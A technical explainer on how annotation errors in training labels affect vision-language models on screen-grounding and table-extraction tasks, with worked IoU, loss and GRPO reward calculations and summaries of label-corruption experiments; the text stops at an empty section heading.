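# How annotation errors affect vision-language models on grounding and structured-output tasks

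## Grounding tasks, structured outputs and where their labels come from

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. These models can describe photographs and answer questions about charts, and developers also train them for grounding and structured output, two tasks where a rough answer is of little use. Grounding means finding the place in an image that an instruction or description refers to and giving its coordinates. Structured output is an answer in a fixed form, such as a list of boxes, a table or a JSON record (JSON is a plain-text format of named fields that other programs can read). A program that operates a computer needs grounding, because even a correct plan to press "Save" fails if the click lands on "Delete". A program that turns scanned invoices into database entries needs structured output.

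Models learn grounding and structured-output tasks from examples that pair an image with a label, the answer the model is trained to give. Training sets for screen grounding now contain millions of labels, most of them produced by software. Some labels are wrong, and training treats them the same as correct ones. How much harm they do depends on how precise the answer has to be, how answers are scored and which training method uses the labels.

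### Clicking an icon

A 24×24-pixel bell icon in a 1,920×1,080 screenshot covers 576 of about two million pixels, or less than 0.03% of the screen. That is small but not extraordinary, since the average element covers 0.13% of the screen in GroundCUA, a set of desktop screenshots with hand-drawn boxes (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025, *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*).

Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, define a grounding example as a screenshot, an instruction and a box, the rectangle that marks the element's position. The model has to produce a point inside the box. For the bell, the training record might look like this:

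```
image:        screen_0412.png  (1920 x 1080)
instruction:  "Open the notifications"
box:          [1200, 300, 1224, 324]
answer:       {"action": "left_click", "coordinate": [631, 289]}
```

The box gives the left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels, counted from the top-left corner of the screen. The last line is the text the model learns to write. Its numbers are positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 along each side, whatever the size of the image, which many current models use instead of pixels. The centre of the icon is at pixel (1212, 312). Dividing 1212 by the width, 1920, and multiplying by 1,000 gives 631. Doing the same with 312 and the height, 1080, gives 289. When the model answers, a program called a parser extracts the two numbers from the text and converts them back to pixels. If the parser cannot find them, Li Chen and colleagues count the answer as a miss.

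The model writes the location as text, one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, here often a single digit). *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) gives "x=523, y=217" as a typical output. The format varies between models. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, train their model to write raw pixel positions, while *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) asks for fractions between 0 and 1 with three decimals. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that its model family moved to the 0–1,000 grid to cope better with images of different sizes and shapes. *LookAnything* (2026), which had to convert the outputs of many models to one scale, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 0 to 999 and that Google's Gemini models put the vertical coordinate first.

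Some of these differences are harmless. *CutVerse* (2026) converts Qwen3-VL's answers as if the grid ended at 999, which shifts a click by less than two pixels on a 1,920-pixel screen. But reading the bell's coordinates in the wrong order sends the click to pixel (555, 681), on the other side of the screen.

Instead of writing coordinates in ordinary digits, developers can divide the image into about 1,000 steps and add a special token for each to the model's vocabulary, as *Structuring GUI Elements through Vision Language Models* (2025) describes. The *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) tested this for screens and found that it did worse than plain text, which scored 88.9, while two versions with special tokens scored 83.2 and 74.6.

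### Turning a picture into a table

For structured output, suppose that a page contains an image of this small table:

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 15 |
| South | 9 | 11 |

The training record pairs the image with text from which a program could rebuild the rows and cells. In HTML, the language of web pages, the last row reads `<tr><td>South</td><td>9</td><td>11</td></tr>`, where `tr` encloses a row and `td` a cell. *InstructTable* (2026) tests general models with a prompt that requests the table as HTML and nothing else. *PubTables-v2* (Smock, Sokolov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tables from scientific articles, stores every table as a grid, as HTML and as a JSON list of cells.

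Real tables are harder than this one because they are large and have headings that span several columns. In the part of PubTables-v2 made up of long and wide tables, the median table has 152 cells. Many records also include a box for each row, column or cell, so a structured output can contain dozens of small grounding problems.

### Three scores

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose a model draws a box of the right size for the bell, but 8 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share a strip of 16 × 24 = 384 pixels and together cover 576 + 576 − 384 = 768 pixels, so the IoU is 384 / 768 = 0.5. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Researchers usually set a threshold above which a box counts as correct. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results at both 0.5 and a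 very strict 0.95.

Point-in-box scoring counts a predicted click as correct if it falls inside the annotated box. The centre of the displaced box is at (1220, 312), and a click there is correct because 1220 lies between 1200 and 1224. If the box had slipped by 13 pixels, its centre would be at 1225, one pixel beyond the edge, and the click would score zero. A click in the corner of the icon scores the same as one in the middle, which is appropriate because both would open the notifications. Point-in-box scoring also hides small errors, so *OS-Atlas* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports IoU alongside it.

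Exact match counts a structured output as correct only if every part of it is correct. If a model transcribes the table above and writes "1" where the image has "11", eight of the nine cells are right (89%), but the exact-match score for that table is zero. If three out of four tables are perfect, exact match is 75%. High exact-match scores are harder to reach on larger tables. A model that gets each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would transcribe a nine-cell table perfectly 91% of the time and a 152-cell table only 22% of the time.

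Softer measures give credit for partly correct tables. GriTS lines up the cells of two grids, adds up how similar the matched cells are, doubles the sum and divides by the total number of cells in both grids. TEDS treats each table's HTML as a tree and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The choice of measure can greatly change how accurate a model appears. Smock and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a GriTS score of 0.92 for cell content on the long and wide tables, but only 16% of its tables were right in every cell.

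### Two ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model to reproduce labelled answers. The model receives the screenshot and instruction, and training adjusts it so that the labelled text becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the input and yₜ is the token at position t of the labelled answer. Li Chen and colleagues use the centre of the box as the answer, and since the rest of the text is a fixed wrapper, most of the loss falls on the coordinate digits. The formula contains no notion of distance. For a label of 631, an answer of 632 misses by two pixels on the example screen and an answer of 931 misses by 576, but each has one wrong digit, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the penalties can be similar. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GTA1*, raise a different objection: any point on the icon is a valid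 click, and fine-tuning on the centre penalises all the others.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to one question and favours those scoring above the group's average. The model first writes a group of answers to the same screenshot and instruction, eight of them in Li Chen and colleagues' experiments. A rule then gives each answer a reward. Yang and colleagues use 1 for a click inside the box and 0 for a click outside; Li Chen and colleagues use a reward that falls off smoothly from the centre of the box, and Zhu and colleagues build theirs around IoU. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

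Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

If two of eight clicks land in the box, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each hit has an advantage of +1.73 and each miss has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it caps the size of each step. When all eight clicks hit or all eight miss, every reward equals the mean, so the example has no effect. The labeled box is used only to compute the reward, not as text for the model to copy.

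### Making the labels

A grounding record needs a box and an instruction, and these often come from different sources. The easiest source of boxes is the code that draws the screen. A browser holds each web page as a tree of elements and can report each element's rectangle. A script opens the page, saves a screenshot, goes through the tree and records the rectangles of the visible elements that a user could click. Wu and colleagues started from about four million web pages. For desktop programs, they used the accessibility tree, the list of interface elements and positions that a program gives to assistive software such as screen readers. They needed a different tool for each of Windows, macOS and Linux, and a script that clicked through programs to open new screens. Li Chen and colleagues avoided real desktop programs by collecting 54,425 records from an imitation of Windows 11 that runs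 in a browser.

This method generates the box automatically, and often the element's name too. Its main weakness is that the code may not match the screenshot. If a menu is still sliding into place when the script takes the screenshot, the image shows it in one position and the tree may give another. Yang and colleagues attribute such shifts to animations, timing and slow rendering. Even on a still page, the layout rectangle can differ from the clickable area, for instance when a designer has rotated or enlarged an element. *GoClick* (2026) lists other errors: invisible elements, boxes that extend past the edge of the image, and text in the code that differs from the text on screen.

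Accessibility trees also have gaps, because they depend on work that developers may not do. *TargetFinder* (2026) notes that accessibility is off by default in most systems and takes extra code to support. Gou and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of a million home pages in which 95.9% had accessibility errors. A bell icon that has not been given a name, for example, is likely to be missed. Feizi and colleagues suspect that automatic collection favours elements with text and under-represents small icons.

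Labels for tables can come from a similar pairing. Many scientific articles exist both as PDF and as HTML or XML, and Smock and colleagues match the text of the two versions to find where each cell sits on the PDF page. The row and column structure comes from the article author's markup, and the matching program adds the positions. Matching sometimes fails, so they keep a table only if its cell texts differ between the versions by less than 2% on average and by no more than 20% in any cell. For full pages, they drop the whole article if one table fails, since otherwise a page could contain a table with no label. These checks don't catch errors in the author's own markup, such as a column heading that is only partly marked, which need a separate correction.

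An element detector is a vision model that needs no code, only an image, and returns boxes around the things it recognises. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes such a pipeline for photographs, in which an earlier Qwen model proposes objects, that model and a detector draw the boxes, and a filter removes the doubtful ones. The location in each label is then entirely a model's prediction. A detector can miss a faint icon, merge two neighbours or enclose half a button, and a filter that relies on the model's confidence will keep wrong boxes that the model scored highly.

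Developers also use detectors to check the boxes they get from code. Yang and colleagues discard a record if no box from the screen detector OmniParser reaches an IoU of 0.3 with the label, while Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *GroundGUI*, require 0.5. If the label for a small bell icon is 12 pixels too far to the right, its IoU with an accurate detection is 0.33, so it passes at 0.3 but fails at 0.5.

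A language model usually then writes the instruction, taking the box as given. Li Chen and colleagues show a model the cropped element, along with its role and name from the page code, and request a short command. Another model sees the full screenshot and decides whether to keep, edit or reject the result; people corrected only 19 of the 54,425 records. Wu and colleagues instead give GPT-4o the screens before and after a recorded action and ask it to infer what the user did. In both cases, the generated instruction may describe the wrong thing, perhaps because the name in the code is out of date. It may also fit several elements, since a crop of one bell icon doesn't show whether the screen contains another. Li Chen and colleagues openly accept this ambiguity, and where several targets are plausible, they train and score the model against the one box in the record.

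Drawing boxes by hand removes the dependence on code, but part of the process is usually still automated. In GroundCUA, people drew and named the boxes, and a model wrote the instructions. The annotators of *TargetFinder* corrected software's suggestions, which roughly halved the time. Following written rules, they drew each box one pixel outside the element's visible edge, and where the extent was unclear, they tried the element on a real system. Without such rules, two careful people will draw different boxes, which noticeably lowers the IoU on small targets. A box around a bell icon with a one-pixel margin measures 26 by 26 pixels, and its IoU with a tight box is 0.85, below the strict 0.95 threshold, although neither annotator has made a mistake. People also make errors. In *Aligning benchmark datasets for table structure recognition*, Smock, Pesala and Abraham (2023) inspected 256 tables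 that experts had labelled and found 14 with cells in the wrong row or column.

### Five kinds of label error

These faults fall into five kinds, which apply to screens and tables alike.

| Kind of error | Bell icon | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced box | The box sits 15 pixels to the right of the bell | A cell's box cuts off the last digit |
| Missing box | The bell has no label | One of two tables on a page has no label |
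| Wrong element | "Open the notifications" comes with the box of the settings icon | The "15" for 2025 stands in the 2024 column |
| Ambiguous instruction | "Click the bell" on a screen with two bells | "Extract the table" on a page with two tables |
| Conflicting convention | Some boxes include the word beside the icon, others do not | Some labels give the dollar sign its own column, others do not |

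Estimates of how common these errors are in total vary with the data and with what counts as an error. They range from 15% of the automatically labelled examples that *GUICrafter* (2026) checked by hand to nearly 40% of the public data that *OmegaUse* (2026) pooled.

Ambiguity is the hardest kind of error to detect by program, since the box and the sentence may both be correct. The usual test is to ask people. For *GUI-Primitives* (2026), five annotators judged whether each of 196 instructions was clear on its screenshot, and 11 instructions were not judged clear by a majority. Crowded screens make ambiguity more common. In *WinDeskGround* (2026), a test set of desktops with several open windows, the share of instructions with more than one valid target rose from 4.6% at the easiest level to 15.4% at the hardest.

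An annotation convention is a rule about what to label and how. Unlike the other errors, conflicting conventions can cause problems in training even when each label is correct on its own. If one dataset boxes only the bell icon and another includes a 100-pixel caption to its right, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.19, and the centre of the wider one lies outside the icon. Smock, Pesala and Abraham found financial tables in which some cell boxes included the row of dots leading to the next column and others stopped at the text. Action names can also conflict. Wu and colleagues had to reconcile datasets that used "tap" with datasets that used "click".

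Any of these kinds of error can be random or systematic. Random error varies from example to example with no preferred direction, as when hurried annotators draw some boxes too far left and others too far right. Systematic error repeats in the same way across many examples. For example, if a collection script doesn't account for the height of the browser's toolbar, every box it records will be off by the same number of pixels in the same direction.

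## How a wrong label changes what a model learns

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how often each label occurs, including the wrong ones. Suppose that many training screenshots show a bell icon next to a gear, with the instruction "Open the notifications", and that 90% of the labels point to the bell and 10% to the gear. If the model gives the bell a probability of q and the gear the rest, the average loss is

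L(q) = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, where it is 0.325. A model that gave the bell 99.9% would be right more often, but its loss would be 0.692, so training lowers that probability towards 90%. For any number of possible answers, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. In *Decoding-based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) apply this to numbers written as tokens. They assume that the model can represent any distribution over the possible strings of digits and that training finds the best fit. Real models meet these assumptions only approximately.

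The effect of the wrong labels depends on how a program turns probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, picks the bell every time, so the 10% of wrong labels do no visible damage. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities picks the gear one time in ten. Greedy decoding protects against wrong labels only if most labels are correct among examples that look alike to the model, so it may not help with a rare icon that has three training labels, two of them wrong.

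Random error in position has a similar effect. Suppose the labels for a 24-pixel bell icon scatter sideways in a normal distribution around its true centre, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Training widens the model's predictions until they have the same spread. The centre is still the most probable answer, so a greedy click hits the icon, but 23% of sampled clicks miss it.

A systematic offset shifts the whole distribution. If every label is 13 pixels too far to the right, the model learns to click one pixel past the icon's edge, and more data with the same offset only makes it more confident in the wrong position.

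When labels follow two conventions, the model learns two competing answers. The centre of the example bell is at 631 on the 0–1,000 grid, and the centre of a box that also includes a 100-pixel caption is at 657. If 60% of the labels box only the icon, the model gives 631 a probability of 60% and 657 a probability of 40%. A model trained to minimise squared error would instead predict the average, 641, which lies outside the icon. Greedy decoding picks the more probable answer rather than the average, so the output depends on which convention is more common. Adding a large dataset that follows the other convention can switch the answer for every bell at once, and the same applies to tables whose labels follow different conventions.

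These calculations apply only when the image gives no clue to the error. If the labels are offset only on screenshots from one browser, and the model can recognise that browser, it can learn the offset for that browser and the correct positions for the others. Likewise, when datasets with conflicting labels have distinct visual styles, the model can learn to answer differently for each style instead of giving one uncertain answer.

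### Around 199 and 200

Most language models split numbers into digits, according to the *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, so a model usually chooses the hundreds digit of a coordinate before the others. Suppose the true coordinate is 200 and the labels scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 grid steps. About 46% of the labels are 199 or lower and start with "1", and the rest start with "2". Small differences in position therefore split the labels almost evenly on the most important digit. If the true coordinate were 250, nearly every label would start with "2", and the same split would occur in the second digit, between "4" and "5".

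Uncertainty about the first digit would not harm a perfectly fitted model. It would follow "1" with "9" and "2" with "0", so every answer would stay close to 200. Its total loss would also be the same at 200 as at 250, since the labels are equally uncertain in both cases. But an imperfectly fitted model could write "2" and then continue as though it had written "1", producing 299, an error of 190 pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. A similar mistake at 250 gives 259, an error of only 17 pixels.

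The standard loss doesn't account for how far the predicted digit is from the labelled one, so it does little to prevent such slips. *PanoGrounder* (2025), a system for locating objects in 3D scenes, adds a penalty that grows with that distance. The penalty still applies to each digit separately, so when the label is 199, a first digit of "2" gets the same penalty whether the model would have gone on to write 200 or 299.

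Zhu and colleagues tested their model near these boundaries, using boxes on photographs. The share of boxes reaching an IoU of 0.95 was 2.4 percentage points lower near multiples of 100, and 0.6 points higher near multiples of 10, than the 33.2% for other coordinates. These results fit the argument only loosely. The group near multiples of 100 included boxes at the edges of images, which may be harder for other reasons, and the researchers had not added any label errors.

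A model also needs enough data to average out random error in the last digits. In Song and Bahri's analysis, each extra binary digit of precision makes the fitted distribution finer but doubles the part of the error that comes from limited data. When they fitted a broad normal distribution to 16,384 samples, the best precision was about five binary digits, or 32 steps, far coarser than a grid of 1,000. With fewer samples and more digits, their model did better than the formula predicts, apparently because it produced smoother distributions than the raw data. Averaging is harder for grounding models in one respect, because most screenshots have only one label for each instruction, so any averaging has to happen across different images.

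### The same error on a smaller target

An error of a few pixels matters more on a small target. If a label has the right size but sits d pixels to one side of an element that is w pixels wide,

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

When a box is shifted horizontally, its height cancels out of the IoU calculation. A 10-pixel shift leaves a 200-by-40 button with an IoU of 190/210 = 0.90, but a 24-by-24 icon with 14/34 = 0.41, so only the button's label would pass a threshold of 0.5.

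*A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (2021) gives a more extreme case. When the shift grows from one pixel to four, both across and down, the IoU of a 6-by-6-pixel object falls from 0.53 to 0.06, while that of a 36-by-36-pixel object falls only from 0.90 to 0.65. Zhu and colleagues found that moving every coordinate by one grid step lowered IoU by only 2.0% for small objects and 0.9% for large ones, but their "small" objects cover up to 5% of the image. For the 24-pixel icon on a 1,920×1,080 screen, moving the box one grid step across and one down lowers the IoU to 0.78.

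These comparisons assume an error of a fixed number of pixels, such as one caused by an unrecorded toolbar or a late screenshot. Some errors grow with the size of the element. If a box is shifted by 10% of its width and 10% of its height, the overlap is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its area, and the IoU is 0.81 / (2 − 0.81) = 0.68 at any size.

Point-in-box scoring is more lenient, since the centre of a label shifted by 10 pixels still lies inside both the button and the icon. On the icon, though, it is only two pixels from the edge. Suppose the model's clicks scatter sideways with a standard deviation of 5 pixels and have no vertical error. Clicks centred on the icon hit it 98% of the time, but shifting their centre 10 pixels to the right lowers that to 66%. The same shift makes no practical difference on the button. Label error thus adds to the model's own error, which can be large on small elements.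 Park, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *R-VLM* that an existing screen-grounding model was less accurate on smaller elements and often clicked near the target but outside it.

Park and colleagues use a loss that also trains on boxes close to the label, giving less weight to those that overlap it less. Training therefore penalizes a predicted box near the label less than one far from it. The loss cannot correct a systematic offset in the labels, because it measures closeness to the label rather than to the true element.

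### Wrong labels as wrong rewards

In GRPO, the label only determines which answers earn a reward, so a wrong label has no effect until some of the model's answers match it. Suppose the model makes eight clicks, six on the true target and two on a neighbour that the dataset wrongly labels as the target. Only the two wrong clicks earn a reward. As in the earlier example with two hits in eight, each rewarded click has an advantage of +1.73 and each correct click has −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to click the wrong element.

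If all eight clicks hit the true target, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the example. The harm therefore depends on how often the model already makes the mistake that the label rewards. If it clicks the neighbour 25% of the time, 90% of groups contain at least one such click, but if it does so 1% of the time, only 8% of groups do. When only one of the eight clicks lands on the neighbour, that click receives a large advantage, +2.65.

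In fine-tuning, the more confident the model is in the right answer, the more strongly a wrong label trains the model away from that answer. A wrong label adds 0.69 to the loss when the model gives that label a probability of 50%, and 4.6 when the probability is 1%. The opposite holds under GRPO, where wrong labels should do the most damage early in training and on targets that are easy to confuse, such as two similar icons side by side. Under GRPO, a label on an empty patch of the screen mostly wastes computing time.

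A confident model is protected from a wrong label only if the reward is exactly 0 or 1. If the reward instead falls smoothly with distance from the label, eight clicks on the true target get slightly different rewards. GRPO subtracts the mean of these rewards and divides by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If four clicks earn 0.01 and four earn 0.02, the advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. Training then favors the clicks nearest the wrong label, even though all eight were correct.

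The coarse reward has another advantage when a box is slightly misplaced. In the example where the label is shifted 13 pixels to the right of the bell, suppose the model's clicks scatter around the bell's true centre with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. About 42% of the clicks fall inside the labelled box, and 98% of those are also on the bell. The first updates would therefore favour clicks on the right-hand side of the bell, which still work. Fine-tuning on the centre of the labelled box would train the model to click outside the bell.

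### How much reward error is too much

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how much reward error GRPO can tolerate. They use two rates. The false-negative rate, FN, is the probability that a correct answer earns no reward, and the false-positive rate, FP, is the probability that a wrong answer earns one. On average, a correct answer earns 1 − FN and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference is

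J = 1 − FP − FN

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, correct answers have an average advantage over wrong ones of J/σ. In the simplest version of the analysis, the probability p of a wrong answer changes during training at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction. Above zero, wrong answers become rarer; at zero, training drifts; below zero, wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, the theory predicts that reward errors slow learning without changing where it ends. At J = 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps. The formula also implies that learning is slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, and that it cannot start at all if the model never produces a correct answer.

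Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs, with eight attempts per problem and randomly flipped rewards. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | FP | FN | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
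| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The threshold appears where the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that noisy and clean runs reach the same final accuracy, but this is still untested because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, before the noisy ones had caught up. Rad and colleagues also switched off the penalty that many training runs use to keep a model close to its starting point. With that penalty, their equations give a final accuracy that depends on J, so label errors would permanently lower accuracy.

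False positives did more damage than false negatives at J = 0.3. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar gap for GRPO, where average accuracy fell from 48.4 to 46.8 with 10% false positives and to 47.8 with 10% false negatives. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), however, when the two rates were swapped, results were sometimes better with more false positives and sometimes with more false negatives, and the paper concludes that its results do not establish a general preference.

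To apply J to grounding, suppose that a share w of the boxes sit on the wrong element. Correct clicks earn nothing on those examples, so FN = w. A wrong click earns a reward there only if it lands on the particular element that the label marks. If a fraction s of wrong clicks do so, and the other boxes are accurate, FP = ws and

J = 1 − w(1 + s)

With 40% wrong boxes and s = 1, the worst case, J is 0.2, so the theory predicts that the model learns slowly but in the right direction. With 15% wrong boxes, J is at least 0.7.

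This average doesn't show how a wrong label differs from a random flip. A wrong box is wrong every time the example comes up, while a random flip may make the reward wrong once and leave it correct the next time. On an example with a wrong box, FN is 1 and J is −s, so training goes in the wrong direction if the model sometimes clicks the labelled neighbour. A positive average helps only if what the model learns from correctly labelled examples carries over to the mislabelled ones.

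### Errors that a model can learn

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) make this objection to studies based on random flips. They tested fixed errors by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 math problems, each with one of the model's own wrong answers as its reference answer. Accuracy on three groups of benchmarks was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct answers, and about the same as or lower than after training with a reward that checked only the format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Methods designed to correct for random reward errors did not help.

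Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to a loop in which training rewards the mistakes a model already makes. The same loop could arise in grounding when an older model or element detector draws the boxes and the new model tends to confuse the same elements. In that case, s is close to 1.

When they replaced the answers with random integers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This drop is harder to explain with the simple account, because a model should rarely match a random integer and most groups should therefore have taught it nothing. One possible reason is that each accidental match has a large effect on training. In their groups of 16, a single rewarded answer has an advantage of +3.87.

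*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic reward errors on sums of decimal numbers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the reward also accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, accuracy improved for a while and then stalled. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to earn a reward, which left almost nothing to learn from. The researchers then accepted only the half of that range above the correct answer, or only the half below it. Fewer wrong answers earned a reward at the start, but the final results were worse, especially for one of the two models. This is probably because a one-sided range steadily pushes the model in one direction.

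Errors in boxes are closely parallel. If a box is too large, near misses on every side count as correct, so a model trained with it may stop improving before its clicks are precise enough. A displaced box mainly lets through near misses on one side. The calculation for the 13-pixel shift suggested that early updates would do little harm, but the result on one-sided errors gives reason to doubt that this would last through a long run. That result also shows that J, measured before training, can rank two sets of labels in the wrong order.

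Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. Even for random errors, the threshold is only a rough guide. In their survey, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4, while Qwen2.5-7B lost less than four points when 40% were flipped. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical, so applying the results to screens and tables is an inference from the mechanism.

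### Missing boxes and long answers

A missing box has little effect when the task is to find one named element. The element never appears as a target, so the model gets less practice with it but isn't trained to avoid it. The effect is much larger when the model has to list everything in the image, because the list ends with a "stop" token. If a screen has ten buttons and the label contains eight, fine-tuning makes "stop" more probable after the eighth. The model learns to write shorter lists if the omissions are random, and to leave out a particular kind of element if they are systematic, for instance because icons without names never get a box.

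Chen, Saxena and colleagues (2021) found that *Pix2seq*, an early model that wrote boxes as text, tended to stop before it had listed every object. They suggested two possible causes: annotators had missed some objects, and the model was uncertain. Stopping early lowered average precision by only 1–2% but lowered recall, the share of real objects found, by more. Making the stop token less likely raised recall but often produced spurious and repeated boxes.

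*LMM-Det* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a more recent vision-language model. Photographs in COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, have about seven labelled boxes each, and some objects, such as books, are only partly labelled. After training on COCO and a second dataset, the model also produced about seven boxes per image. Its average recall was 50.5%, against 70.9% for a specialised detector. Li and colleagues partly blame incomplete labels, and they added boxes from a detector to the training data to increase the number of boxes per image. The matching averages suggest this explanation but don't establish it, because they would also appear if the labels were complete and the model had learned the usual number of objects.

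GRPO can also teach a model to omit items. Suppose a page has four tables but the label contains only three. If the reward is F1, which combines precision and recall, an answer with the three labelled tables scores 1. An answer with all four has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.86. The complete answer gets the lower reward, so training makes it less likely.

Longer answers are also less likely to pass exact match. With 99% accuracy per cell and independent errors, as in the earlier example, a model transcribes about 61% of 50-cell tables perfectly. Independence is a strong assumption, because one missed cell can shift the rest of a row. At the same cell accuracy, the share of perfect tables could be as low as 50% if no table had more than one error, or as high as 99% if all the errors fell in a few badly garbled tables.

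If 1% of labelled cells are wrong and the errors are independent, 39% of 50-cell training tables contain at least one mistake. Fine-tuning is fairly tolerant of this because the model can still learn from the correct cells in each table. But in GRPO with an exact-match reward, a perfect transcription of any of those tables gets a reward of zero, and only an answer that reproduces the label's mistakes gets a positive reward.

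Giving credit for each cell softens the penalty, but normalising the rewards can restore it. If seven of eight answers transcribe the table perfectly and the eighth repeats the label's one mistake, the seven correct answers each earn 0.98 and the eighth earns 1. The eighth answer then has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the others had earned nothing. Other differences between the eight answers would usually weaken this effect, so it should matter most for models that already transcribe tables almost perfectly.

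## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of label errors by adding errors on purpose. They train one model on the original labels and an identical model on labels they have corrupted by a known amount. If nothing else differs, any performance gap larger than the usual variation between training runs comes from the added errors. Two experiments from 2026 corrupted bounding boxes, and several others corrupted the answers to text problems.

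### Boxes shifted at random

Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026), in *Think, Look, and Revise*, trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to answer questions about images using tools such as an object detector and a zoom function. Their system, ReVISE, learns to check what the tools return. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on about 50,000 questions, with eight answers per question. Each final answer must list boxes around the objects the model relied on.

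The GRPO reward is the sum of four parts. Three concern the answer, the format and whether a self-correction ended in a correct answer. The fourth scores the boxes by averaging the IoU between each predicted box and the labelled box that fits it best, then adding any improvement over the model's first attempt.

Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the labelled boxes. When Cheng and colleagues inspected 1,000 training examples by hand, they found about 98% of the boxes correct. They then added random error to the boxes and trained again:

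x′ = x + σwε, y′ = y + σhε, ε ~ N(0, 1)

Here x and y are coordinates of the box, w and h are its width and height, and ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The researchers set σ to 0.05 or 0.10, so a coordinate typically moves by 5% or 10% of the box's size. A model that predicted the original boxes perfectly would have an average IoU with the noisy labels of about 0.86 when σ is 0.05 and about 0.74 when σ is 0.10.

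| Boxes used for the reward | CountBench | CVBench | BLINK-HARD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.92 | 83.83 | 63.89 | 74.21 |
| 5% jitter | 74.30 | 83.08 | 63.37 | 73.58 |
| 10% jitter | 71.27 | 79.76 | 60.52 | 70.52 |
| No box reward | 73.68 | 81.15 | 61.20 | 72.01 |

The original boxes raised the average score by 2.20 points over training with no box reward. With 5% jitter, the model kept most of that gain. With 10% jitter, its average was 1.49 points below that of the model trained with no box reward, and it scored lower on all three benchmarks. Most automatic filters would still accept boxes with this much error. A filter that requires an IoU of 0.5 with an accurate detection, like the one in *GroundGUI*, would keep nearly all of them.

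It is surprising that random error did this much harm. The shifts have no preferred direction, so the original box should still earn about the highest reward on average, and the theory of random reward error then predicts slower learning. The harm may arise because GRPO compares the eight answers by their total reward. If all eight are correct, even small differences in IoU can decide which of them training favours. Training may then reinforce poor reasoning because its box happened to match a shifted label. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

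The gap could also be partly due to chance, because Cheng and colleagues give only one score for each condition, without error bars. The agreement between the three benchmarks doesn't rule this out, because all three test the same trained model, and a second training run could move all the scores together.

The benchmarks test counting and spatial reasoning, with questions such as how many objects an image contains or which of two is closer to the camera. They don't test clicking, and the jitter results don't include the accuracy of the model's own boxes after training. On the 24-pixel bell icon, 10% jitter would move an edge by only about 2.4 pixels, which would change a point-in-box reward for few clicks. The results are therefore better evidence about IoU-based rewards than about binary ones.

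Cheng and colleagues take the 98% figure as a sign that errors as severe as 10% jitter are uncommon in their data. But the hand check counted boxes with noticeable errors, while the jitter moved every box a little. A person checking by eye might not notice a 5% shift, particularly if Gemini made the same small mistake throughout. The researchers acknowledge that GRPO's cap on step size cannot remove a systematic bias in the boxes.

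### Shuffled boxes on medical scans

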